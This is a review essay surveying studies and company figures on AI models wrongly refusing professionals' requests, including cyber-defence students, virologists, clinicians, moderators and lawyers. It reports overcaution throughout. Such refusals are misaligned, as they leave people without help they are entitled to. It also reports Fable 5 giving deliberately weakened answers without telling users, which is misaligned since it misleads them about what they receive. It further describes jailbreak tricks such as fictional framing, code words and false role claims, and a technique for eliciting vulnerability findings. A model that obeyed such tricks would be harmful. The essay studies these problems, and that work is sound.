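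The embeddings reached 0.827, while attack words and authorisation phrases together reached 0.572. Refused prompts also resembled each other. On average, the models had refused 32.7% of the ten prompts most similar to a refused prompt, compared with 12.3% of the ten most similar to an answered one. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models were reacting to similarity in meaning to harmful requests, not to a list of forbidden words.

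The first half of that is plausible, but the low score for keywords is only weak evidence that vocabulary has no effect. Only about 5% of the prompts contained an attack word, so a predictor based on those words alone would reach only about 0.54, even though the models refused such prompts almost three times as often. The embeddings also carry information about words missing from the list, including "malware" and "ransomware".

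The analysis also cannot show whether the models were reasoning badly. A model that carefully considered what each answer would enable would treat similar requests similarly, so its refusals would be predictable from the text too.

### How far to trust the numbers

The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of a set list of phrases. Some of these clearly signal a refusal, such as "I can't help", but others, such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", can also appear in helpful answers. If a malware analyst asked what a script does, the researchers would count a correct answer containing the words "potentially malicious" as a refusal.

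Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. They marked 35% as refusals, while the search had marked 50%, and the two agreed on 80% of the answers. These figures imply that about 35 of the 100 answers the search marked as refusals were not refusals, and that it missed about 5 refusals among the other 100.

This does not necessarily make the rates upper bounds, though Campbell and colleagues say it does. The search marked only 12.2% of answers in the full data, so the 200 must have been an unusual sample. If the error rates were the same in the full data, correcting the errors would remove about 100 answers from the refusal count and add about 100 others, leaving the total close to 12%.

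The rates for individual tasks are less reliable than the total. Helpful answers about malware or insecure settings contain many warnings, so false matches are probably most common in the tasks with the highest reported rates. The 43.8% rate for system hardening could also come from as few as 7 refusals out of 16 prompts.

All three models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the study on 2026 models. The study also measured only what the models wrote, so it can't show how often a separate misuse classifier would have blocked the same students. The nearest recent evidence on such blocking is Alfano and colleagues' test using harmless security requests.

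Campbell and colleagues want models to take authorisation into account. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) also argues that current policies restrict defenders too much, but it proposes judging requests by technical content instead of stated intent. The framework considers how much a request contributes to an attack, how risky and technically complex it is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users are likely to ask for it, which is something like a base rate.

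This seems the better approach for anonymous users, whose claims nobody can check, though it would not separate the ransomware analyst from the attacker.

### Biology and the value of matched requests

Weidener and colleagues came closer to a controlled experiment with RefusalBench, which has 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set pose the same protein-design task for different targets. In one set, each prompt asks for a protein that binds tightly to a different target: a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a *Staphylococcus* toxin that US law regulates as a potential weapon. Since the task is the same within each set, a difference in refusals should come from the target.

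Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models identical prompts in May 2026, and the share of outright refusals ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Refusal rates depended far more on the company behind the model than on the country where it was based. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher with Anthropic's models, though the estimate is very uncertain (roughly 6 to 78 in the more cautious analysis). Almost all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code, which the researchers take as a sign that the refusals came from the system around the model.

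Models that refused more prompts were not necessarily better at telling risky prompts from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this ability with Youden's J, the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked seventh in total refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower on J than earlier versions and refused no more of the risky prompts, which implies that it refused more of the harmless ones.

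The prompts are not perfectly matched. The toxin prompt labels its target a "select agent", the US legal term for such materials, so a model could be reacting to the label. J also treats refusing the toxin prompt as correct, but a protein that binds a toxin could be the start of an antidote.

The results in *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) are more reassuring. Fifteen experts wrote 144 harmless biology prompts and 398 that models should refuse to answer for the general public. Most of the 52 models tested answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered 76.3%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which answered 78.7%. Their wrongful refusals were concentrated on topics close to the dangerous ones. Sonnet 4.6 also refused the most prompts that should be refused, at 96.4%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6%.

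But a virologist can learn very little from the 98%. Of the 398 prompts that models are supposed to refuse, 149 concern dual-use research, such as general methods for engineering viruses. Marshall and colleagues would let verified scientists get answers to these, but BioTIER counts a refusal as a success even when a working virologist is asking.

BioTIER suggests that detection can improve without more overblocking, at least on easy material. Between May and early July 2026, the share of prompts Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly refused, out of those it should refuse, rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by at most about two percentage points. Over the same period, the share of its refusals that came from Google's interface rather than the model's own text rose from zero to almost 100%. A new or stricter filter is the likely explanation.

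Results were much worse on complete research tasks. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a biosecurity hazard. The 16 combinations of model and agent software refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks, and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Many refused routine tasks about as often as hazardous ones, or more often, so their refusals are little or no evidence that a task is hazardous.

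The most common cause was a filter in the company's interface that acted before the agent began to reason. The results may differ from BioTIER's because BioTIER's harmless prompts are mostly short and conceptual, while an analysis from a real paper contains much more material that could trigger a filter. A refusal also has worse consequences here, because a person can reword a question, but a refusal in the middle of an automated analysis may end the whole run.

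All these biology results predate the changes that Anthropic made to Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026.

### Health

The health tests are much larger but less related to professional work. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built *Health-ORSC-Bench* by having a language model rewrite harmful health requests into harmless ones, then keeping the 31,920 that at least four of seven moderation models classified as safe. Of the hardest 1,000, GPT-5 refused 66.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 49.7% and Qwen-Max refused 0.1%.

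These figures don't measure how likely a clinician is to be refused. Zhang and colleagues tested 30 models and classified a prompt as hard if at least 10 of them refused it. The average refusal rate on the hard set therefore had to be at least a third.

Some of the prompts are also strange. One asks for a scheme for "reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story". No dermatologist would write that. The request is hard to interpret, but it seems to be for a way to make skin images support a false diagnosis. Fifteen models refused it, and it isn't clear that they were wrong.

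Zhang and colleagues counted refusals by keyword. *FalseReject* (2025) points out that this method can miss subtle refusals. Keyword counting also works better on older models. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of GPT-4o's unexplained refusals used the same sentence, while newer models gave reasons and varied their wording.

A second measure in Health-ORSC-Bench suggests the problem was serious. Another model judged whether each answer on the hard set was at least partly useful. GPT-5 scored well even though it had supposedly refused two thirds of the prompts. Qwen-Max had refused almost nothing but gave a useful answer only about 70% of the time.

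Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of phrasing in *CARES*. They had language models write medical prompts at four levels of harm, from harmless to severe, then rewrite each one with tricks for getting past safeguards, such as fictional framing and code words. The models being tested did particularly badly on the harmless prompts and the most harmful ones. Chen and colleagues suspect that disguises which make harmful requests look safe also make harmless ones look suspicious.

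If so, the form of a prompt alone can cause a wrongful refusal. This matters for a novelist with a medical plot, but less for doctors, who rarely ask about intensive care beds in code. The scoring is also strict, because a model that answers a harmless prompt but raises ethical concerns gets zero, the same as for a refusal.

Other health tests found fewer wrongful refusals. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models that gave commands to a care robot. On average they refused 11.9% of harmless instructions, though Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. Unlike OR-Bench, it found no clear relationship between refusing harmless instructions and avoiding harmful ones (correlation −0.099). *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) checked 1,600 answers to questions about altered medical evidence and found no refusals. Medical subject matter alone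 does not seem to trigger refusals.

*OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a test based on the specialist meetings that decide on cancer treatment, uses "clinical over-refusal" to mean wrongly labelling a treatment recommendation that the evidence partly supports. The term "over-refusal" therefore does not always mean that a model declined to answer.

Neither CARES nor Health-ORSC-Bench contains requests that clinicians wrote as part of their work. No health study seems to start from real professional requests, the way Campbell and colleagues' cyber defence study did.

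### Hate speech, moderation and journalism

For people who work with hateful text, the best-studied trigger is confusion between using hateful language and mentioning it. Gligorić and colleagues used statements and rebuttals that are close to matched pairs, because their wording overlaps but their purposes are opposite.

The error rate depended on who the statement was about. GPT-4 wrongly classified 12.15% of the replies to antisemitic statements as hate speech, but only 0.76% of the replies to statements about migrants. In the misinformation test, it made more mistakes when the reply mentioned vaccines or genes, and fewer when the reply used blunt words like "fake" and "lying". It was therefore more likely to misclassify a calm, factual correction than an angry one, which is a problem for people who correct misinformation professionally.

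This trigger was also fairly easy to weaken. Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 a definition of the distinction and some examples, and told it to reason step by step. Its false positive rate fell from 8.89% to 1.55% for hate speech and from 10.21% to 4.18% for misinformation. The share of real hate speech and misinformation it caught also fell, by about 2.4 percentage points. The exact rates are a poor guide to current models, but the improvement came from instructions alone, without any new information about who wrote the text.

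Moderators also have a problem if the model refuses to assess the material. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models asked to judge whether texts were offensive wrongly refused 14.68% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 0% for some models to 87.36% for one. The average was only 1.37% when the task was to decide whether one sentence followed logically from another. The researchers had told the models to answer as particular kinds of people, which may have provoked some refusals, so a moderator who asks for a judgement without assigning a persona might do better.

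Researchers can lose data when models refuse requests. In the experiments for *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), models refused to edit some posts that contained hate speech or other offensive material, and the researchers removed those cases from the analysis. That is understandable, but if models refuse the most hateful posts most often, a study of hate speech could cover only the milder posts.

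No controlled test appears to have measured wrongful refusals of journalists. Gligorić and colleagues name reporters among the people who need to mention harmful language, but they did not test any reporting. Their closest result is that GPT-4 wrongly flagged 28.57% of replies to hate speech that contained quotation marks and 7.23% of those that did not. For replies to misinformation, the figures were 25% and 9.84%. The percentages for replies with quotation marks are consistent with 2 errors in 7 texts and 5 in 20, which are far too few texts to estimate how often a reporter's work would set off a filter.

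## Controlled tests of whether context helps

Most of those tests changed the request, but others keep it the same and change the information the model has about the person asking or the setting. This tests more directly whether context can prevent a wrongful refusal.

### One request in two settings

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses an idea from privacy research called contextual integrity. It holds that whether a flow of information is right or wrong depends on its setting, including who sends the information, who receives it and on what terms. For example, a patient expects her doctor to send her test results to a specialist but not to her employer. By the same reasoning, an explanation of how to pick a lock could be fine on a locksmiths' course but wrong for someone standing outside a stranger's house.

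Sun and colleagues took 450 requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection for testing whether models refuse unsafe requests, and gave each one a safe context and an unsafe one. About 21 crowd workers judged each of the 900 combinations. The researchers report that context substantially affected these judgements (p < 0.0001). The p-value means that chance is a very unlikely explanation, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect. The one deliberate exception is requests about crimes involving children, which the researchers label unsafe in every context.

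Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page compares the verdicts of seven models with those of the human majority. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the majority most often, on 89.5% of the 900 items. GPT-4o agreed least often, on 77.8%, which leaves about 200 disagreements. According to Sun and colleagues, commercial models in particular departed from human judgement in the safe contexts, which is the kind of error that stops professionals from getting help. All seven models are now old.

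The models in this test were given the context as fact, whereas a user of a real service can only claim to be teaching locksmiths. CASE-Bench therefore suggests that models can use true context fairly well, but it cannot show when they should accept a user's claims. The models also judged requests instead of answering them, and crowd workers may not know whether a virology protocol is dangerous.

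Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue more generally in *Position* that research on language models applies contextual integrity without following its fundamental tenets. The theory was meant to explain when sharing information violates privacy norms, and people probably agree much less about who should receive a working exploit than about who should see medical records.

### Where context can come from

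*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists information that could help to identify misuse. It includes the prompt, the earlier conversation, the user's past interactions, other users' past interactions and background information about the user. It notes that a company may want to use only some of these because of cost, privacy and the nuisance of identity checks. Six signals matter most for professionals:

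| Signal | What it could reveal | How an impostor could supply it | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated role or purpose | Why the person wants the answer | Type a sentence | Little, unless the work is confidential |
| The deploying business's instructions | What the service is for, such as a hospital's drug reference | Open a developer account and write them | The business's product and customers |
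| Conversation history | Where a project is heading | Stage a plausible conversation | Everything the user wrote earlier |
| Files and code | Whether the work exists | Copy, forge or steal them | Clients' code, patients' records, a source's documents |
| Account history | How long the person has used the service, and how earlier flags turned out | Buy or steal an established account | Records that the company has to keep |
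| Pattern of requests over weeks | Whether separate requests add up to one harmful project | Hide the pattern by switching accounts | A detailed profile of someone's work |

The signals that are harder to fake also tend to cost more privacy.

### What people say about themselves

Models refused cyber-defence students more often when the students claimed authorisation, but it was unclear whether the claim was the cause. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of lawyers' claims by putting the same prompts to four small open-weight models with and without a sentence such as "I'm a defense lawyer". They turned off the random variation in the models' answers so that a prompt could not succeed by luck on a second attempt.

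The English prompts were 1,000 harmless requests from OR-Bench that sound violent, sexual, illegal or otherwise harmful. Claiming to be a lawyer, or legal counsel at a national supreme court, made every model except Qwen 3 refuse 2 to 20 times as often. Qwen 3 refused only 21 of the 1,000 requests without such a claim, and changed little with one. Two of the models refused more often after the supreme court claim than after an instruction to ignore their restrictions.

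Kucherenko and colleagues then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real criminal judgments by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The table gives refusal rates without and with the supreme court claim. They adapted the claim's wording from prompts that a national supreme court uses.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Apertus 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
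| English | 18.8% → 69.0% | 1.4% → 3.9% | 0.5% → 0.1% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| French | 12.5% → 23.4% | 1.1% → 19.3% | 0.4% → 0.1% | 0.0% → 0.1% |
| German | 25.6% → 28.5% | 0.8% → 2.5% | 0.1% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.4% |

Llama's reaction depended heavily on the language, which suggests that it wasn't based on what a court's lawyer is allowed to see. But the experiment had no control introduction unrelated to law, so we can't tell whether the models reacted to the claim of authority, to the mention of a court or simply to having a sentence in front of the request. The results also come from models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and much larger ones may behave differently.

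Lawyers still have a reason to use such models, because confidentiality rules can keep case files off commercial services. A model that runs on the lawyer's own computer has no account history, so the role the lawyer types in may be almost the only context it gets.

However, *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), a test of questions about eating disorders, reports that a false claim of professional authority made a Qwen model substantially more compliant, while a Gemma model still mostly refused. People also use false role claims to get around refusals, so a model that becomes more compliant whenever a user claims a job title will help some users it should refuse.

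The stated purpose may matter less than the stated role. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) changed the goal of 13 improper requests from misleading others to improving a document, and tried to keep other important features the same. The refusal rate across eight models fell from 44.2% to 41%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 9.6 points to a rise of 5.8, so a moderate effect is still possible. The largest difference came from asking whether a task would be acceptable instead of asking the model to do it, but this is little help to someone who needs the task done.

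Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards* page says that the company prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, even for customers with the highest level of cyber access. This makes sense because attackers have every reason to hide a bad purpose, which makes an admission much stronger evidence than a denial.

Personal details that have no bearing on intent can also affect refusals. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) gave GPT-3.5, a now outdated model, short biographies of imaginary users followed by sensitive requests. The model refused requests for dangerous or illegal information more often when the user was a woman, young or Asian-American. It refused right-leaning political requests 76% of the time for liberals and 44% for conservatives, and left-leaning ones 40% of the time for liberals and 68% for conservatives. It also refused Los Angeles Chargers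 fans consistently more often than fans of most other American football teams.

The political results are more convincing than those on gender and ethnicity. ChatGPT wrote only five biographies for each group, and two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group could produce significantly different refusal rates for requests for dangerous information. Some of the apparent discrimination may therefore come from other details in the biographies. Anthropic says it tests whether attributes such as gender, race and religion bias Claude's answers on topics like jobs and healthcare, but good results on those topics would not rule out uneven blocking of security or biology requests.

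### What the deploying business says

A business that builds a product on an AI model can use standing instructions to tell the model about its users, for example that they are hospital pharmacists. These instructions may help because the user did not write them. But the business may not have checked who its users are, and an attacker can set up their own product.

*MoMHa* (2026), a method for automatically improving the instructions around a model, produced a procedure that checks the user's profession before considering the request. In its example, the model should refuse to help a prosecutor with political activities that the law forbids to public officials, though it could help an ordinary citizen. The procedure scored 0.781 on a combined measure of safety. This is evidence that instructions can make a model refuse more because of a user's role, but it does not show that telling a model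 its users are toxicologists would make it refuse them less.

An employer can also vouch for particular people. On Anthropic's Enterprise plans, an administrator assigns cyber access by role, and developers using Anthropic's API receive it by workspace. An employee cannot get this access just by typing a job title. But the employee gives up some privacy at work, since the employer has to decide whose job involves dangerous material, and the arrangement does not help freelancers.

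### Conversations

A conversation can reveal an intention that no single message does. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues) tests this with pairs of safe and unsafe dialogues about realistic images. In some, the risk builds up gradually. In others, the user asks about the same scene first for a harmless purpose and then for a harmful one. A detector that uses only the latest message would miss much of this, but one that uses the full history can keep flagging a user because of an earlier false alarm.

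The probe that Alfano and colleagues built for Reflection AI's model keeps a running summary as it reads, so each score depends on earlier messages as well as the current one. They compared it with Kimi K3, a general language model that read the text, and set both detectors to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions. They report that the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. In a replay of earlier attacks on Reflection AI's model, the probe cut the attacks' estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, though the attackers had no chance to adapt to it.

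These are good results for catching misuse, but they do not show how much the conversation history contributed, because the two detectors differ in other ways. The labels are also a problem, because a language model assigned them using the conversation so far and a policy under which penetration testing is harmful only if its purpose is malicious, which the model could not check. Passages it could not decide on stayed unlabelled, so the test probably leaves out many of the cases in which a professional and an attacker are hardest to tell apart.

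Five per cent is also a lot for someone who does this work all day, because an analyst who ran 20 such sessions a month would trigger an average of one false flag a month.

A model can also ask for missing context. In interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), mental health professionals contrasted models with clinicians, who ask about the need behind a request. One discussed a model's refusal to tell a user where to find methamphetamine. A clinician might have found out whether the person was in crisis, worried about a relative or trying to buy drugs. One user wanted the model to ask what people mean before it refuses.

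The interviews show what people want, but not whether asking questions reduces errors. An impostor can answer questions too, although a false story becomes harder to keep consistent as the questions get more specific. And if a separate classifier blocks the exchange, the model can't ask the user to explain.

### Files and code

The malware analyst's best evidence might be the rest of her project, including notes on the sample, detection rules and a client's request for a report. This material shows that she is doing a defender's work, and it takes more effort to fake convincingly than a job title. It does not prove that she has permission, because a stolen copy of a company's source code looks the same as the company's own.

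*SameFact* (2026) tests whether models take account of recorded facts. It contains 300 pairs of situations in which an AI agent is about to take an action involving code repositories, data or access controls. The situations in each pair differ in only one fact, such as whether an authorisation record covers the action. According to the paper's subtitle, the same facts "lead to different responses across interfaces", so a penetration tester's written authorisation might make a difference in one tool and none in another.

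In SameFact, the record is true by design. In ordinary use, anyone who can edit a folder can add an authorisation letter, so a model that trusted every letter would be easy to deceive. A company could check the letter with the client, but that would amount to running a verification scheme.

Files are also the riskiest signal for some professionals to provide. A reporter who uploads a leaked archive to prove that her questions are journalism shows it to the AI company and may expose her source. A doctor has a similar problem with patients' records. The files themselves can also trigger the classifier.

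### Accounts and weeks of requests

A harmful project can be split into many requests that each look innocent. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes "stateful defenses", which store a user's past requests and the model's answers, and block the user if together they point to misuse. The stated aim is to leave harmless users unaffected.

Counting flags cannot separate penetration testers from attackers, so such a defence would have to rely on the content of the requests. That might work if, for example, a tester keeps returning to the same client and finishes each project with a list of repairs. It would also help to record the outcome of each flag, because 30 flags that human reviewers cleared are very different from 30 that nobody examined.

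The defence depends on a stable identifier, and the paper acknowledges that attackers may switch accounts. A professional who works through an employer's account usually can't switch, so a bad record may stay with her while the attacker starts again with a clean one. To measure this, researchers would need weeks of genuine requests from specialists as well as simulated attacks. No public test seems to have reported error rates on such data.

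Anthropic already uses some "account trust signals", but its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* doesn't list them or give any figures for their effect. Users therefore can't tell whether a long subscription, a company email address or a clean record would help, or whether Anthropic has incorrect information about them.

A company can use this kind of history only if it keeps the data, which many hospitals, law firms and security companies don't want. Checking credentials may avoid this problem. Organisations in Anthropic's verified-access programme for cybersecurity can use Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, and the model is compatible with Zero Data Retention, an arrangement for customers who don't want their prompts and answers stored.

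### Judging the answer instead of the person

OpenAI has tried to make the user's intent less important. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) opens with two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition from a distance. The older model o3 answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Since both prompts asked for the same information, at least one of those decisions was wrong.

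Safe-completion training teaches the model to consider what its answer would enable. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, general guidance without operational details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. It then practises on further prompts and receives a reward for each answer:

reward = h × s

Here h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it follows the content policy, both between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detailed answer has h = 1 and s = 0.2, a general one has h = 0.6 and s = 1, and a flat refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1. The rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the general answer.

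OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match. The test used to be whether the user wanted instructions for something harmful, and it is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to doing it. Intent still counts, but only as a reason to refuse. If users say they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would otherwise provide.

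Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. On dual-use prompts, the share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher for GPT-5 Thinking than for o3. The two models differ in many other respects, so the training may not explain the whole difference. A fairer comparison used two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Safe completion again made answers to dual-use prompts safer, and it made the safe answers slightly more helpful.

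The biology results are relevant to the virologists whom classifiers block. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the smaller model was as safe with the new training as with the old, and the new training made it about half a point more helpful on a scale from 1 to 4. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

But the helpfulness score is weak evidence of whether a specialist could finish the job. An answer can score 3 out of 4 if it only partly addresses the request or offers a concrete alternative. In the firework example, GPT-5 withheld the figures, recommended safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered a circuit template with no numbers. That would be a sensible reply to a curious member of the public, but a licensed pyrotechnician presumably knows the standards already and asked because she needed the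 numbers.

The same goes for a virologist who needs exact growth conditions or a security researcher who needs a working exploit. Both need the operational detail that the training teaches the model to leave out. A test that counts refusals would score these incomplete answers as successes, so safe completion could make overblocking look rarer without letting many more specialists do their work.

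High-level answers may not be very safe either. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts, each giving the same task a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose. For the ambiguous prompts, an automated judge rated 58% of the high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52% of the direct ones. This suggests that leaving out the steps is often not enough to make an answer safe. It doesn't prove that a high-level answer is more dangerous than a direct one, because models may have given high-level answers mainly to the riskier prompts.

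Answers that replaced the request with a safer task and gave concrete help with it were rated unsafe much less often, at 19%. However, a specialist may then get good help with a different task from the one she asked about.

Prompt wording also still affected whether models answered safely. Uppaal and colleagues tried five versions of each ambiguous prompt, and on average a model answered all five safely in only 53% of the sets. In another 25%, some answers were safe and some were not. Even when GPT-5.4, which had safe-completion training, had already given unsafe details in response to a prompt, it often correctly classified that prompt in a separate test as one that called for a limited answer or a refusal.

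Judging the answer still requires knowing who will read it. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2026), evaluators rated the safety of health and finance advice from three models. Advice for highly vulnerable users scored 5 out of 7 when the evaluators knew nothing about the user, and the same advice scored 3 when they knew the user's circumstances. A detailed answer about a poison may well be safer than it looks if the reader is a toxicologist, but the study did not test professionals.

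## Companies' own figures on blocked requests

Controlled tests use prompts that researchers choose, so they can't show how often safeguards stop real users. Companies can measure this because they see the traffic. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 and deliberately set to block almost all biology requests. Anthropic has since published several figures on how often its safeguards intervene. These figures measure different things, though most sound reassuring.

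### Under 5% of sessions

At launch, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that more than 95% of sessions in its early data involved no fallback. These are percentages of all sessions on the model, whatever the user was doing. A session counts once however many messages trigger a classifier, and the 5% figure includes both justified and mistaken triggers. Anthropic published the announcement on release day, so the early data presumably came from staff and early-access customers, whose work may have differed from the public's.

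A much lower figure from the same week, 0.03%, is Anthropic's estimate of the traffic affected by a separate limit on Fable 5's help with some AI development tasks (Fortune, 2026). In those cases the model gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user, so there was no fallback to count. By autumn, Anthropic listed a narrow set of such tasks among those where the switch to another model is meant to be visible.

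Rates per session and per request can differ greatly. In an invented example where sessions average 50 requests and each affected session has one flagged request, a rate of 5% of sessions equals 0.1% of requests. Because a fallback lasts until the user switches back, a security researcher might spend three hours on the weaker model and add only one flagged request to the total.

The 5% average was almost irrelevant to biologists. Anthropic had set Fable 5 to fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 on most biology and chemistry requests, so a virologist would probably have hit a fallback in nearly every working session. The average could stay under 5% because most people use the model for other subjects.

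### How the safety margin works

Anthropic explains its biology safeguards with a diagram that orders requests from clearly benign on the left to clearly harmful on the right, with dual-use requests in between. The classifier's boundary falls somewhere along this line. Fable 5 answers requests to the left of the boundary, and the rest go to a weaker model.

Because its classifier is imperfect, Anthropic sets the boundary for blocking on the benign side of where dual-use work begins. The classifier therefore also blocks some requests that are very likely benign. With this safety margin, a dangerous request that the classifier mistakes for a slightly safer one will probably still be blocked.

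The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many jailbreaks unlock only a narrow behaviour, and a minor jailbreak may unlock only requests within the margin, which are unlikely to be harmful. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any previous launch.

In cybersecurity, the margin overlaps with what Anthropic calls "low-risk dual use", which includes scanning publicly accessible systems, testing encryption protocols for research, and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but says it still blocks "a large fraction". It considers log analysis, patch management and incident response benign, and treats any blocks of such requests as likely false positives.

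The original rule on vulnerabilities was hard for users to apply. Anthropic wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not easily find, but allow at least some searches for vulnerabilities that those models could easily find. A programmer scanning her own code can't know in advance which kind she will find. Which vulnerabilities belong to each kind also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

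### The case for blocking so much

Anthropic says Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give malicious actors capabilities they couldn't get anywhere else. If someone used it to develop a biological weapon, the result could be catastrophic.

In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus used to deliver gene therapies. Anthropic reports that its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, did better than specialised protein models, although it had not explicitly trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow selection of questions about bioweapons, and the company was no longer certain that this was enough.

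Anthropic also argues that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It cites the US intelligence community's judgement, in its 2026 threat assessment, that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Like the attacker with the ransomware, such an actor could send exactly the same requests as a legitimate researcher.

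Finally, Anthropic says that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. With a very broad classifier, everyone outside biology could start using it while the research continued.

The argument about time is convincing for June 2026. A biologist who got an answer from Opus 4.8 was hardly worse off than if Anthropic had held Fable 5 back from everyone. But this argument can justify blocking benign requests only temporarily, until a better classifier lets them through. A lasting block on professional biology has to be justified by the risk of catastrophe and the difficulty of detecting intent.

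The argument about disguise is a good reason to think that no classifier will solve the problem for professionals. Anthropic plans to offer them verified access instead. But a state weapons programme could also find a virologist with real credentials to apply, so the argument is some reason to doubt that plan too.

The argument about catastrophe depends on how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do. An episode in June shows that a block sometimes withholds only help that is available elsewhere. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

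Anthropic then tested other models. Many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic said the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, but it still trained a new classifier to block the technique. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls.

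According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The behaviour it blocks was also available from weaker models. The classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how much more often.

### What the August update changed

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a more precise biology classifier. The company had rewritten the constitution to describe benign uses in detail, with comments from internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier to match. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users should see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, and healthcare professionals should get more help with clinical tasks.

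Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". So working biologists are blocked by policy, not by classifier error. A perfect classifier would enforce that policy more consistently, and any virologist whose requests now reach Fable 5 would lose that access.

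The policy also makes the error rate look better. Because professional virology is within the classifier's intended scope, Anthropic could block a virologist's dual-use requests without counting them as false positives. Anthropic lists biology among the categories where its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026, but doesn't give the rates.

In August, Anthropic described the 85% as the fall in biology-related fallbacks. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* described it as the fall in how often the safeguards fire on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The difference matters if professional requests made up much of the original total. Suppose there were 1,000 biology fallbacks before the update, 700 on elementary questions and 300 on professional work. Cutting only the elementary fallbacks by 85% leaves 105 of them and all 300 professional ones. The total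 falls by about 60%, and the professional share rises from 30% to 74%.

If the total fell by 85% while the classifier kept blocking professional work as before, professional requests made up at most 15% of the original fallbacks. That is possible, since far more people ask about their symptoms than about viral proteins.

Neither version gives the rate before the update. An 85% reduction would leave 12% of someone's biology requests falling back if the rate had been 80%, and 1.5% if it had been 10%. A patient and a medical student could easily have started from different rates, and their rates may not have fallen by the same proportion.

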